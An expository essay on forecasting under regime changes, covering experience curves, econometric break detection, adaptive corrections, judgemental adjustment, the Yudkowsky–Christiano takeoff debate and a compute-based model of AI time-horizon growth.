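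The other weak assumption is that someone can forecast the inputs. Suppose Wright's law holds exactly and cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A forecaster who expects one doubling over the next decade, when there are actually three, will overestimate the cost by a factor of about 1.6. Such mistakes have been common. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, projected that solar installation would level off, while it actually kept growing. A modeller who took production from those reports would have forecast solar costs badly even if the law relating cost to production were accurate.

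Extrapolators conclude that a mechanistic model often replaces one extrapolation with several. The modeller still has to project production, research spending or material prices, usually by extending their past trends, and then assume how they combine. A trend in the final quantity at least has a record of past errors.

Modellers can answer that they often don't need to forecast the input. A minister deciding whether to end a subsidy controls the input and wants to know what will happen with and without it. A trend model gives the same forecast either way. This defence is strong for policy advice, but it does little to help someone who has to predict when an advance will happen.

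### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated this question in 2021 as it applied to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano had argued that takeoff would be gradual enough for the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such warning in the economic figures.

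In a transcript published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as a default that needs no defence. He argues that anyone who forecasts smooth results is making a claim about the curve relating inputs to outputs, and so should describe that curve and justify it. His example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a thousand generations and almost to nothing after ten thousand. If this multiplication factor rises by 0.2%, to 1.001, they instead grow to about 2,700 and then to roughly 22 million. Someone who knew the factor would have reason to expect this growth, but someone who only extended the trend in the reactor's past output would not.

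He makes a similar point about evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that humans have, but their effect on the world is far less than proportional. Christiano had already answered this argument in his essay, writing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness but AI companies are, so their products should become useful gradually.

Christiano extended the available trendlines and estimated when they would cross the human level. He expected smooth progress mainly where many people already spend heavily on improvement, because competitors there have found most of the easy gains. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky described the difference as one between an industry and an innovation. Christiano compared AI with semiconductors, aircraft, solar panels and genome sequencing, and thought that Yudkowsky was comparing it with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky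 suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them. Christiano denied doing this and asked for examples other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aircraft, which Christiano thought had to improve a great deal before it mattered.

The board game Go was the best test case in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and it partly supports each of them. By Christiano's account, Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind's programs then jumped ahead of that trend, by about ten years on his best guess, so a plain trend model failed. Christiano attributed much of the jump to extra computing power and to the arrival of a large laboratory in a field that individual programmers had led. He thought that a curve relating playing strength to research spending would have been roughly right,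 though he said that he did not know the history in detail. He therefore had to include research spending to defend his view that progress is smooth, which moved him some way towards Yudkowsky's demand for a curve relating inputs to outputs.

Yudkowsky's position has a different difficulty. The physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, could measure how close the pile was to a multiplication factor of 1 as they added material, so they knew roughly when the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody has an agreed measurement of that kind for AI, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view therefore ruled out almost nothing in advance. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing program, Christiano expected its yearly revenue to start below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation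 or by a massive leap within two.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, declines to forecast dates from trends in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity may follow a straight line, but nobody knows which level of it brings which ability. A mechanism whose key quantity nobody can measure gives a reason to distrust the trend, but it doesn't supply a forecast to use instead.

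### Why steady growth hides the cause

Christiano's curve for Go would need data in which research spending changed independently of time. For most technologies such data are scarce, and a short calculation usually credited to the researcher Devendra Sahal shows why this matters. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

cost = c₀ × e^(−μt)

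production = z₀ × e^(gt)

The production equation gives the date as t = ln(production / z₀) / g. Putting this into the cost equation gives

cost = c₀ × (production / z₀)^(−μ/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/g. Moore's law and Wright's law therefore fit the same data equally well, regardless of which, if either, describes the real cause. Haavelmo had seen the general problem. When all the outside influences on a system follow regular paths over time, a statistician can write almost any quantity as a function of almost any other, but that function does not show what would happen if one of those influences left its path.

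Falling costs could even be the cause of rising production rather than the result. Suppose university research that has nothing to do with production cuts a technology's cost by 10% a year. If a price cut of 1% makes people buy 3% more, sales will grow by about 37% a year. Cost will then fall by about 21% with each doubling of production, which looks like a typical experience curve, but a government could not lower the cost by subsidising production.

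The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. Suppose cost has been falling by 0.10 a year in log terms while production grew by 0.31, and production growth then halves. Moore's law still implies that cost will fall to 37% of its present level in ten years, while Wright's law now implies 61%. The gap is 0.5 in log terms. With the solar-like volatility used earlier and a 20-year fitting window, the ordinary error of a ten-year forecast has a larger standard deviation, 0.58, so a decade of slower production growth in one technology might not show which law is right. Researchers need data on many technologies, or a larger and more sudden change, such as the rise in American military production in the Second World War, which happened because the government ordered it and not because prices had fallen.

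Engineers can also break a product's cost down into its causes. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote an equation for the cost per watt of a solar module, using quantities such as the module's efficiency, the amount and price of the silicon in it and the size of the factory. They calculated how much the change in each quantity had contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed most, almost a quarter of the total. When they grouped the changes by origin, they found that research and development had contributed most over the whole period, but that economies of scale had contributed almost as much after 2001.

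A breakdown like this lets a forecaster ask how much more each cause can contribute. For example, an ordinary silicon cell cannot turn more than about 30% of sunlight into electricity, so efficiency gains can't keep lowering costs at their old rate forever. The breakdown also gives some idea of which cost reductions would stop if factories stopped growing. But the equation explains past costs. A forecast for 2040 would need a separate forecast for every quantity in it, and an engineer in 1980 might well have left out some of the improvements that came later.

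### Compute and the time horizon of AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this approach to METR's time horizon. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute behind AI research grew exponentially. Companies may not be able to keep increasing compute at that pace through 2030, and the paper examines how a slowdown would affect the horizon.

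Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, which is the compute C used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency A of its algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from half the compute, A has doubled. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in A takes more experimental compute than the last.

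Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. A faster rise in A would make the bottom outgrow the top and slow A down again. Algorithms therefore end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

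growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth of compute turns a 7-month doubling time into 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so compute varies while A stays almost fixed. For Llama they measured horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and they estimated other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark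 its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models had less text relative to their size, whereas the developers of the models in METR's series probably kept that ratio closer to constant. After they corrected for this, the slope explained 94.9%.

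The corrected slope puts γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends slightly at the top. If the bend is real, a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The forecast bases its path for compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that growth continues afterwards at the final year's rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

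The slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If horizon growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

### What two parallel trends can't prove

The proportional law depends on compute causing both kinds of progress. The historical record can't establish this, for the same reason it can't separate Moore's law from Wright's. If the horizon had doubled every seven months for reasons unrelated to compute, a chart of the horizon against compute would show the same straight line on logarithmic scales. Money could also explain part of the pattern, since more capable models attract investors, who pay for more chips.

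The Llama and Qwen comparison is better evidence than the historical trends because it varies compute while holding the algorithms fixed. But it tests only the direct effect of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Their central figures imply that roughly half of the past growth in the horizon came from better algorithms. Their evidence doesn't show whether those algorithms would have arrived more slowly with less compute for experiments, which makes a large difference if the growth of compute halves.

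| Assumption | New doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve only through experimental compute | 14 months |
| Algorithms also depend on researchers, whose number keeps growing | about 13 months |
| Algorithms improve at their old rate whatever happens to compute | about 9.5 months |
| The horizon does not depend on compute at all | 7 months |

The 13-month figure comes from a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% if the number of researchers kept rising as it had at OpenAI. The 9.5-month figure follows from their estimates of γ and algorithmic progress. The comparison between model families makes the last row hard to believe, but it gives no basis for choosing among the other rows.

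Their second equation also leaves out research done by AI. It treats experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed that progress up. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and then improve it faster, without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim accuracy only up to the point where such a loop begins. Whether the loop fades or sustains itself depends on a threshold much like Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, and other forecasters have built models around it. METR's finding that progress in Anthropic's models sped up without faster growth in training compute fits poorly with a strictly proportional law, although growth in experimental compute could account for some of the speedup.

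The date of 2033 also depends on one company's spending plans from the autumn of 2025. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and published a web tool that converts any other compute path into a path for the horizon. Used this way, the model can estimate how much difference a slowdown in compute would make, which a trend in the horizon alone cannot.

On the path they chose, the model and the old trend give nearly the same forecasts until about 2028. Even then, it would take time to see which was right, because a year after compute growth halved, the horizon would still be a little more than half of what the old trend implied. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr estimates that the METR series has about 20 effective data points, too few to reliably tell a break in the trend from noise.

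## The case for expecting breaks and adapting to them

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, expect every forecasting model to be wrong in ways its builder doesn't know about, and the economy to shift abruptly from time to time. They therefore ask which shifts do the most damage to forecasts and which methods recover soonest. Forecasters who extend trends and those who model mechanisms instead look for a relation that will survive a regime change.

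Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, blame most large forecast failures on location shifts, which are changes in the average around which a series, or its growth rate, varies. For example, unemployment might vary around 5% for decades and then around 8%. A change in the slope of a cost trend is also a location shift, because the average yearly change in cost is different afterward. After such a shift, a cruder model may forecast better than the model that fitted the past best, or than one that had the causes exactly right.

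### How a correct model goes wrong

Suppose unemployment tends to return to 5%, closing half of any gap each year, and an economist has discovered this rule exactly:

forecast = latest rate − 0.5 × (latest rate − 5)

A change in labour law then raises the normal rate to 8% and alters nothing else. The table leaves out random disturbances and starts from a rate of 5%. Its last two columns show remedies discussed below.

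| Years after the shift | Actual rate | Economist's model | Model plus its last error | Last year's change repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 7.25 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 7.63 | 6.13 | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 6.31 | 7.81 | 8.00 |

The economist's forecast is 1.5 points too low every year. New data don't help, because the rule always moves the forecast back towards the old normal rate. The errors continue until the economist changes the 5 in the formula.

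Other mistakes are less harmful. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) divides forecast errors into seven sources and examines whether each one pushes forecasts in one direction or only scatters them more widely around the outcome.

| Source of error | In the unemployment example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in an average during the forecast period | The normal rate rises to 8% | Errors in one direction |
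| Shift in a response | Unemployment closes a third of the gap each year, not half | More scatter, and sometimes errors in one direction |
| Wrong average in the past data | The economist missed an earlier shift | Errors in one direction, which tests on past data should reveal |
| Wrong or missing variable | The model leaves out oil prices | More scatter |
| Inaccurate data | The latest published rate is a point too high | Can push the forecast in one direction |
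| Imprecise estimates | The economist estimates 0.45 instead of 0.5 | Mostly more scatter |
| Random events | A large employer goes bankrupt | More scatter |

If oil prices keep varying around the same average, leaving them out of a model makes its forecasts less precise but not wrong on average. This is because the model's constant term already includes their average effect. The omission causes lasting errors only when the average oil price shifts. Adding more causes to a model therefore doesn't protect it if the averages it relies on can still move.

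A change in how one variable responds to another is often hard to see in the forecasts, but it could badly mislead a minister who uses the model to choose a policy. Clements and Hendry accept that policy advice needs a causal model, but argue that forecasting is a different task, in which a model with no causal content can do better.

### Correcting for recent errors

Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast:

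corrected forecast = model forecast + latest forecast error

In the unemployment example, the first forecast after the shift is still 1.5 points too low. Adding 1.5 to each later forecast makes it exactly right, even though the economist doesn't know what changed.

Real errors also contain random noise, and the correction carries last year's noise into this year's forecast. If the noise is independent from year to year and has standard deviation σ, the average squared error of the corrected forecast is 2σ². If a shift puts every forecast off by b, the average squared error without the correction is σ² + b². The correction therefore helps only if b is larger than σ.

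For a technology like solar modules, the shift in slope is often smaller than the yearly volatility. If the volatility σ is 0.15 and the shift b is 0.10, correcting by the latest error makes the next forecast worse on average, even if the cost really has stopped falling. Averaging several errors since the shift works better. Correcting by the average of n errors adds σ²/n to the average squared error and removes b², so it improves the forecast once n exceeds 2.25. That takes three years of data, provided the forecaster knows when the shift happened.

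Differencing means forecasting changes instead of levels, so that an old average drops out of the formula. In its simplest form, the forecaster repeats the latest change:

next change = latest change

Clements and Hendry explain why such a crude rule can beat a careful model. The latest change comes from the actual economy, so it already reflects every past shift and every variable the model omits. However, the rule again doubles the noise. In the unemployment table, it overshoots by 0.75 points in the second year, and the error then halves each year.

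Farmer and Lafond's random walk already provides part of this protection because it recovers immediately from a jump in level, though not from a change in slope.

Castle and colleagues tested these remedies on British economic growth during the recession that began in 2008. They estimated their models on data up to the end of 2007, then made 14 forecasts of annual growth, each one quarter ahead. A model based only on past growth had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were on average 1.1 points too high. Intercept correction reduced the typical error to 0.98 and nearly eliminated the bias. A larger model that included inflation and interest rates did worse, with a typical error of 2.04, but a differenced version using the same estimates reduced this to 1.14. The test used growth figures as published in July 2011, and forecasters in 2008 had rougher ones. Intercept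 correction is based on the latest error, so it depends heavily on the accuracy of the latest growth figure.

For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, the same remedies made the forecasts worse. The best model related unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth, and allowed for breaks in the earlier data. Its typical error was 0.79 percentage points, and intercept correction raised this to 1.13. Output had fallen by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, much less than a model based on output growth alone had forecast. The relation with interest rates held, which supports forecasters who model mechanisms. However, this case covers only six yearly forecasts, and methods that adapt to shifts did best in two earlier periods of upheaval, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980.

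### How much of the past to use

A forecaster can also adapt by estimating the trend from recent data only. A short fitting window soon drops the years before a shift, but its estimate is noisier. If the slope changed by D, s years ago, and the window covers m years, with m at least as large as s, the average squared error of the estimated slope is

(D × (m − s) / m)² + K²/m

where K is the yearly volatility. The first term comes from the old years still in the window, and the second from noise. The next table gives the square root of this sum, the typical error in the estimated yearly slope, for D = 0.10 and K = 0.15.

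| Fitting window | No shift | 5 years after a shift | 10 years after | 20 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 10 years | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 20 years | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| 40 years | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.055 |

The 5-year window recovers first, but it is so noisy that five years after the shift it is barely better than the 10-year window. After ten years, even the 20-year window gives a better estimate than the 5-year window, although half of its data come from before the shift. The 40-year window is the best of the four if nothing changes, but it is still the second worst two decades after a shift. The choice of window also matters for AI, because METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double depends on the year the window starts.

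A forecaster who knows when a trend shifted can sometimes estimate the new trend better by keeping some data from before the shift. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a review of the field by Rossi (2021), explains this result, which the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007. In the example, three years after the shift, using only the three new years gives an average squared error of 0.0075 in the slope. Adding the last two years before the shift lowers the error to 0.0061, because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias from the old slope. With three or more old years, the error rises again.

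Instead of cutting the data off at one date, a forecaster can give older years gradually less weight. A common way is to update the estimated slope each year:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest change

Five years after a shift, about a third of the old slope's influence remains, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. In the long run, this estimate is about as noisy as one from a nine-year window. According to Rossi, declining weights like these are best when the slope drifts slowly, while equal weights within each stable period are better when it changes abruptly. The forecaster usually doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

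Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed forecasting with every window length and averaging the results, and Rossi reports that this has worked well in practice. Averaging the forecasts of different models follows the same idea. If a shift makes one model's forecast 4% too high and another's 2% too low, their average is 1% too high. In the British growth test, the average of 12 methods had a typical error of 1.16 points and came fifth out of 13.

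Averaging forecasts helps less when the models share a weakness. Moore's law and Wright's law usually err in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts can't correct much of the error.

### Finding the date of a break

A forecaster who could recognise a shift quickly would not need to compromise over the window. For a slope, recognition is slow. Suppose the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and knows when it may have changed. The average of n yearly changes since then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. A shift of 0.10 reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

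0.10 = 2 × 0.15/√n

which gives n = 9. After nine observations the shift is only on the threshold, so random variation hides it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the forecaster needs about 18.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the old slope too. If 20 years of data precede the shift, the wait for the shift to exceed two standard errors grows from 9 years to 17. If only 9 years of data precede it, the shift never exceeds two standard errors, because the estimate of the old slope is too uncertain.

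The date of a break is usually unknown as well. In 1998 the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a widely used method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. In its simplest form, the method fits one average before each possible date and another after it, then picks the date that leaves the smallest total squared error. It then tests whether the improvement over a single average is larger than such a search would produce by chance, and repeats the search in each of the two parts.

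Searching many dates for a break requires a stricter test, because each extra date adds another chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm once in 20 times, and 20 independent tests would give at least one 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 dates is a simple but rather strict remedy, which raises the threshold from two standard errors to about three.

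At that threshold, a shift of 0.10 takes about 20 years to detect instead of nine, even if the forecaster knows the old slope. If the forecaster must estimate the old slope from 20 years of earlier data, the shift never quite reaches the threshold. With 40 years of earlier data, detection takes about 41 more years, and few technologies have a price record that long.

*Econometric forecasting of climate change*, by Castle, Hendry and Miller, applies a more ambitious search to atmospheric carbon dioxide. It considers a one-off jump and a change in trend for every year from 1862 to 2018, or about 310 candidates. A 5% significance level would produce about 16 false findings by chance, so the paper uses 0.01%. The search finds changes in trend in 1966 and 1997. Extending a single trend gives a concentration above 680 parts per million in 2100, but allowing for the two changes lowers the forecast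 to about 540. A larger model that also includes temperature, ocean heat and sea level gives almost 600. The outcome won't be known for decades, and the equation behind the 540 figure still fails some statistical checks. But the comparison shows how much a distant forecast depends on the choice of breaks near the end of the data.

### What has worked in practice

Rossi reviewed forecasts of growth, inflation, share prices and exchange rates, and found little reason to hope for one reliable model. Interest rate differences between Britain and the United States predicted the exchange rate somewhat better than a random walk until about 1990, but seem to have stopped helping after that. Several predictors of share returns did well during the oil shocks of the 1970s but later did worse than the historical average. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the useful predictors of growth were different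 from those that had worked in normal times.

An average over a long test can hide changes in forecast performance. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low for most of the 1970s and then too high for two decades. Over the whole period, these errors partly cancel out, so the forecasts look less biased than they were at any one time. Rossi therefore recommends scoring forecasts over a moving window of recent forecasts.

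She also advises forecasters to test the forecasts directly instead of testing the model's parameters for breaks. A break in a parameter doesn't always harm the forecasts, because two changes can offset each other. Forecasts can also get worse when no parameter has changed. Suppose a model of inflation leaves out oil prices, and a $10 rise in the oil price always has the same effect on inflation. If oil prices become more volatile, the model's errors grow, but a test for a change in the effect of oil would find none.

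Rossi illustrates the risk of trying many methods with a swindle that the econometrician Halbert White described. Each week, a newsletter writer tells half the people on a list that the stock market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then drops those who received the wrong forecast. If the list starts with 10,240 people, ten remain after ten weeks, and all of them have seen a perfect record. A researcher who tries hundreds of combinations of windows, weights and corrections on the same data can be fooled in the same way, even if nobody intends to deceive.

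### Damage limitation

The main objection to adaptive methods is that they respond to a break only after it has happened. Clements and Hendry concede that the rule of repeating the latest change "does not really 'forecast'" but follows outcomes after the event. In the unemployment table, all three methods make the same error in the first year. A central bank that forecasts every quarter can recover from one bad forecast, but a company that builds a power station based on one 20-year price forecast can't, because it will have spent the money before the forecast adapts.

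Adaptive methods can also treat a single jump as a change in slope. The 25% import duty from the earlier example raises the log price of solar panels once, by 0.22. With a 5-year window, this reduces the estimated yearly fall in log price from 0.10 to about 0.055 for as long as the jump stays in the window. A ten-year forecast made during that time would be more than 50% too high, compared with about 12% with a 20-year window.

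The latest figure may also be wrong. Castle and colleagues note that with only one new data point, nobody can tell a measurement error from a break. This matters because a forecaster should discount a measurement error but adjust the forecast after a break.

Defenders of the approach reply that predicting breaks is rarely possible. According to Castle and colleagues, the break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the model must already include that information, the forecaster must have a way to choose the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to use. Forecasters can sometimes model a break as it unfolds, but Castle and colleagues report that this has done little better than the simpler corrections. They describe adaptive methods as insurance that sacrifices some accuracy in stable periods to prevent a long run of errors in the same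 direction after a shift.

The calculations above support part of this reply. Proving that a slope has changed takes nine years in the easiest case, but adjusting the forecast improves it on average after three years. A forecaster who waits for proof will, on average, have less accurate forecasts for most of the years in between. This holds only if the slope really changed, and a forecaster who adjusts to every suspicious three-year run will often be reacting to noise.

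The best length for the estimation window depends on how often the slope changes. Suppose the slope shifts by 0.10 at regular intervals and yearly volatility is 0.15. If the shifts come about every 30 years, a 10-year window and a 20-year window have the same average squared error in the estimated slope. The 10-year window is more accurate than the 20-year window if shifts are more frequent, and less accurate if they are rarer.

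## The case for judgement, alone or added to a model

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a particular night. The equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going this Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Relying on the equation would now be absurd. Psychologists call this example the broken leg case, and Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

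A regime change can put a forecaster in the same position. The equation has no term for a broken leg because hardly anyone in its data had one, just as a cost trend has no term for a subsidy that stayed the same throughout the price record. Adaptive statistical methods respond only after a forecast has gone wrong, and a mechanistic model helps only if its builder thought of the relevant cause. The main argument for judgement is that people can take account of a fact as soon as the news arrives, even if it has never mattered before and there are no data on its past effects.

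### Why Meehl still preferred the formula

Meehl treated the broken leg as a rare exception. His book compared two ways of predicting what would happen to patients, students and prisoners. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts informally, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them. About 20 studies had compared the two by 1954, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In the earliest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as a prisoner's previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this count, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

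Grove and Meehl later collected 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, reporting an average advantage of about 10% for the formula. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, so they could have noticed a broken leg.

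When a clinician and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, one of them must be right. If clinicians were right in most of these disagreements, they would beat the formula overall. They don't, so they must usually be wrong when they overrule it. But Grove and Meehl add that many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and have nothing to do with special news. Overruling the formula because of special news, such as a broken leg, might therefore improve predictions, with the gains hidden by the clinician's other mistakes. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

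The cinema example also shows how strong news must be to reverse a prediction. An 84% chance of a visit means odds of 5.25 to 1, so the news must be more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A hip cast easily meets this standard. If the sociologist hears instead that Professor X looked tired on Friday afternoon, and tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home, the chance of a visit falls only to 72%, so the sociologist should still predict one. People who overrule formulas too often are treating weak evidence like this as if it were as strong as a hip cast.

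According to Grove and Meehl, the broken leg example is convincing because both the injury and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast can't walk to the cinema. News of a regime change seldom meets both conditions. A law that ends a solar subsidy is a definite fact, but its effect on panel prices is uncertain. If a laboratory is rumoured to have found a much better way to train AI models, both the discovery and its effect are uncertain.

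These studies are weaker evidence about regime changes than about ordinary prediction, because most of them applied a formula to people much like those it was designed for. Grove and Meehl discuss moving a formula to a different clinic, where it would probably lose some accuracy. If it was 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere, they argue, a loss of 10% would still leave it ahead. They also point out that clinicians learned their rules of thumb elsewhere, so the move affects them too. When the best weights differ between two populations, adding up the factors with equal weights usually works better than carrying weights from one to the other. This suggests that a crude formula may stay accurate after a change in conditions better than a finely tuned one, but even a crude formula can't account for a new factor that it leaves out.

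### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies that supply shops provide a more direct test. Their software projects future sales from past ones, and planners then adjust the forecast if they know about something exceptional, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the sales that followed. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues take as a sign of optimism.

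Arithmetic helps explain why the size of an adjustment matters. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 boxes, and a promotion raises actual sales to 1,400. Adding 300 boxes to the forecast cuts the error from 400 to 100, while adding 900 raises it to 500. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the size needed, so planners have a lot of room for error when they respond to a real event. If nothing exceptional is happening, the right adjustment is zero, and any change makes the forecast worse on average. Planners probably make most of their large adjustments because of definite events, and many of their small ones because of weak hints or a wish to contribute something.

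The planners' success is consistent with Meehl's argument. The software usually used only past sales, and a planned promotion is close to Meehl's broken-leg case because the company has decided on it and has seen the effects of earlier ones. A forecaster who expects a new policy to change the cost of batteries has much less experience of similar events. The planners' optimism is also a warning for technology forecasts, because the people who know most about a product often stand to gain from its success.

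### Too much reaction and too little

Forecasters have to recognise a regime change before they can adjust for it. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people do this in three experiments, two on estimating probabilities and one on making predictions. In such experiments, participants see a series of signals, such as red and blue balls, from a source that may switch to a different mix. They know how likely a switch is and how reliable the signals are, so the researchers can compare their answers with the correct ones.

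Three signals in a row can justify much less confidence that a source has changed than a single signal does, if they come from a more stable source and are noisier. In one example, a source of coloured balls has a 2% chance before each draw of switching permanently from 40% blue to 60% blue. After three blue balls in a row, the probability that it has switched is only 13%. A second source has a 20% chance before each draw of switching from 10% blue to 90% blue. After a single blue ball, the probability that it has switched is 69%.

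Massey and Wu found that people overreacted most in stable, noisy settings and underreacted most in unstable, clear ones. They attribute this to system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals in front of them and too little to the system that produced those signals. A later experiment with 30 people, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found that system neglect also described their answers well.

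The pattern also appears when people forecast a series of numbers. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, participants overreacted to their own forecast errors when conditions were relatively stable and underreacted when they were relatively unstable. The rule for updating can be written as

new forecast = old forecast + α × latest error

where α should be small in a stable setting and large in an unstable one. Suppose the right values are 0.1 and 0.8. A person who knows that the settings differ but doesn't adjust enough might use 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The bias cost participants more accuracy in stable settings, so treating noise as change did more damage than missing real changes.

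Yearly technology costs often resemble the stable, noisy setting. In the earlier solar example, the yearly volatility of 0.15 was larger than the change in slope needed to stop costs falling. If the laboratory results carry over, people who watch such a series will announce too many breaks, and they will tend to react too slowly early in an epidemic, when cases double every few days and the reports are reliable. Outside the laboratory, forecasters aren't told the chance of a regime change or the reliability of the data, so they have to judge those too and may get them wrong.

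### Stating the causes in advance

Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy tried to use forecasters' knowledge of causes without letting people alter forecasts freely. In *Causal Forces* (1993), they sorted the causes acting on a series into five categories. The forecaster picks one, and that choice helps set how much weight each of several extrapolations gets in the final forecast.

| Causal force | Expected effect | Example |
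|---|---|---|
| Growth | Pushes the series up, whatever it did recently | Number of users of a new vaccine |
| Decay | Pushes it down, whatever it did recently | Production cost of a solar panel |
| Supporting | Strengthens the current trend | Sales of a product that is more useful when more people own it |
| Opposing | Works against the current trend | Price of a metal, if high prices lead companies to open new mines |
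| Regressing | Pulls the series towards an average | A football team's results after an unusually lucky season |

The temporary rise in solar prices in the 2000s shows how this could help. A trend fitted to those years alone would have predicted further increases, but a forecaster who had recorded decay as the causal force would have given that trend little weight.

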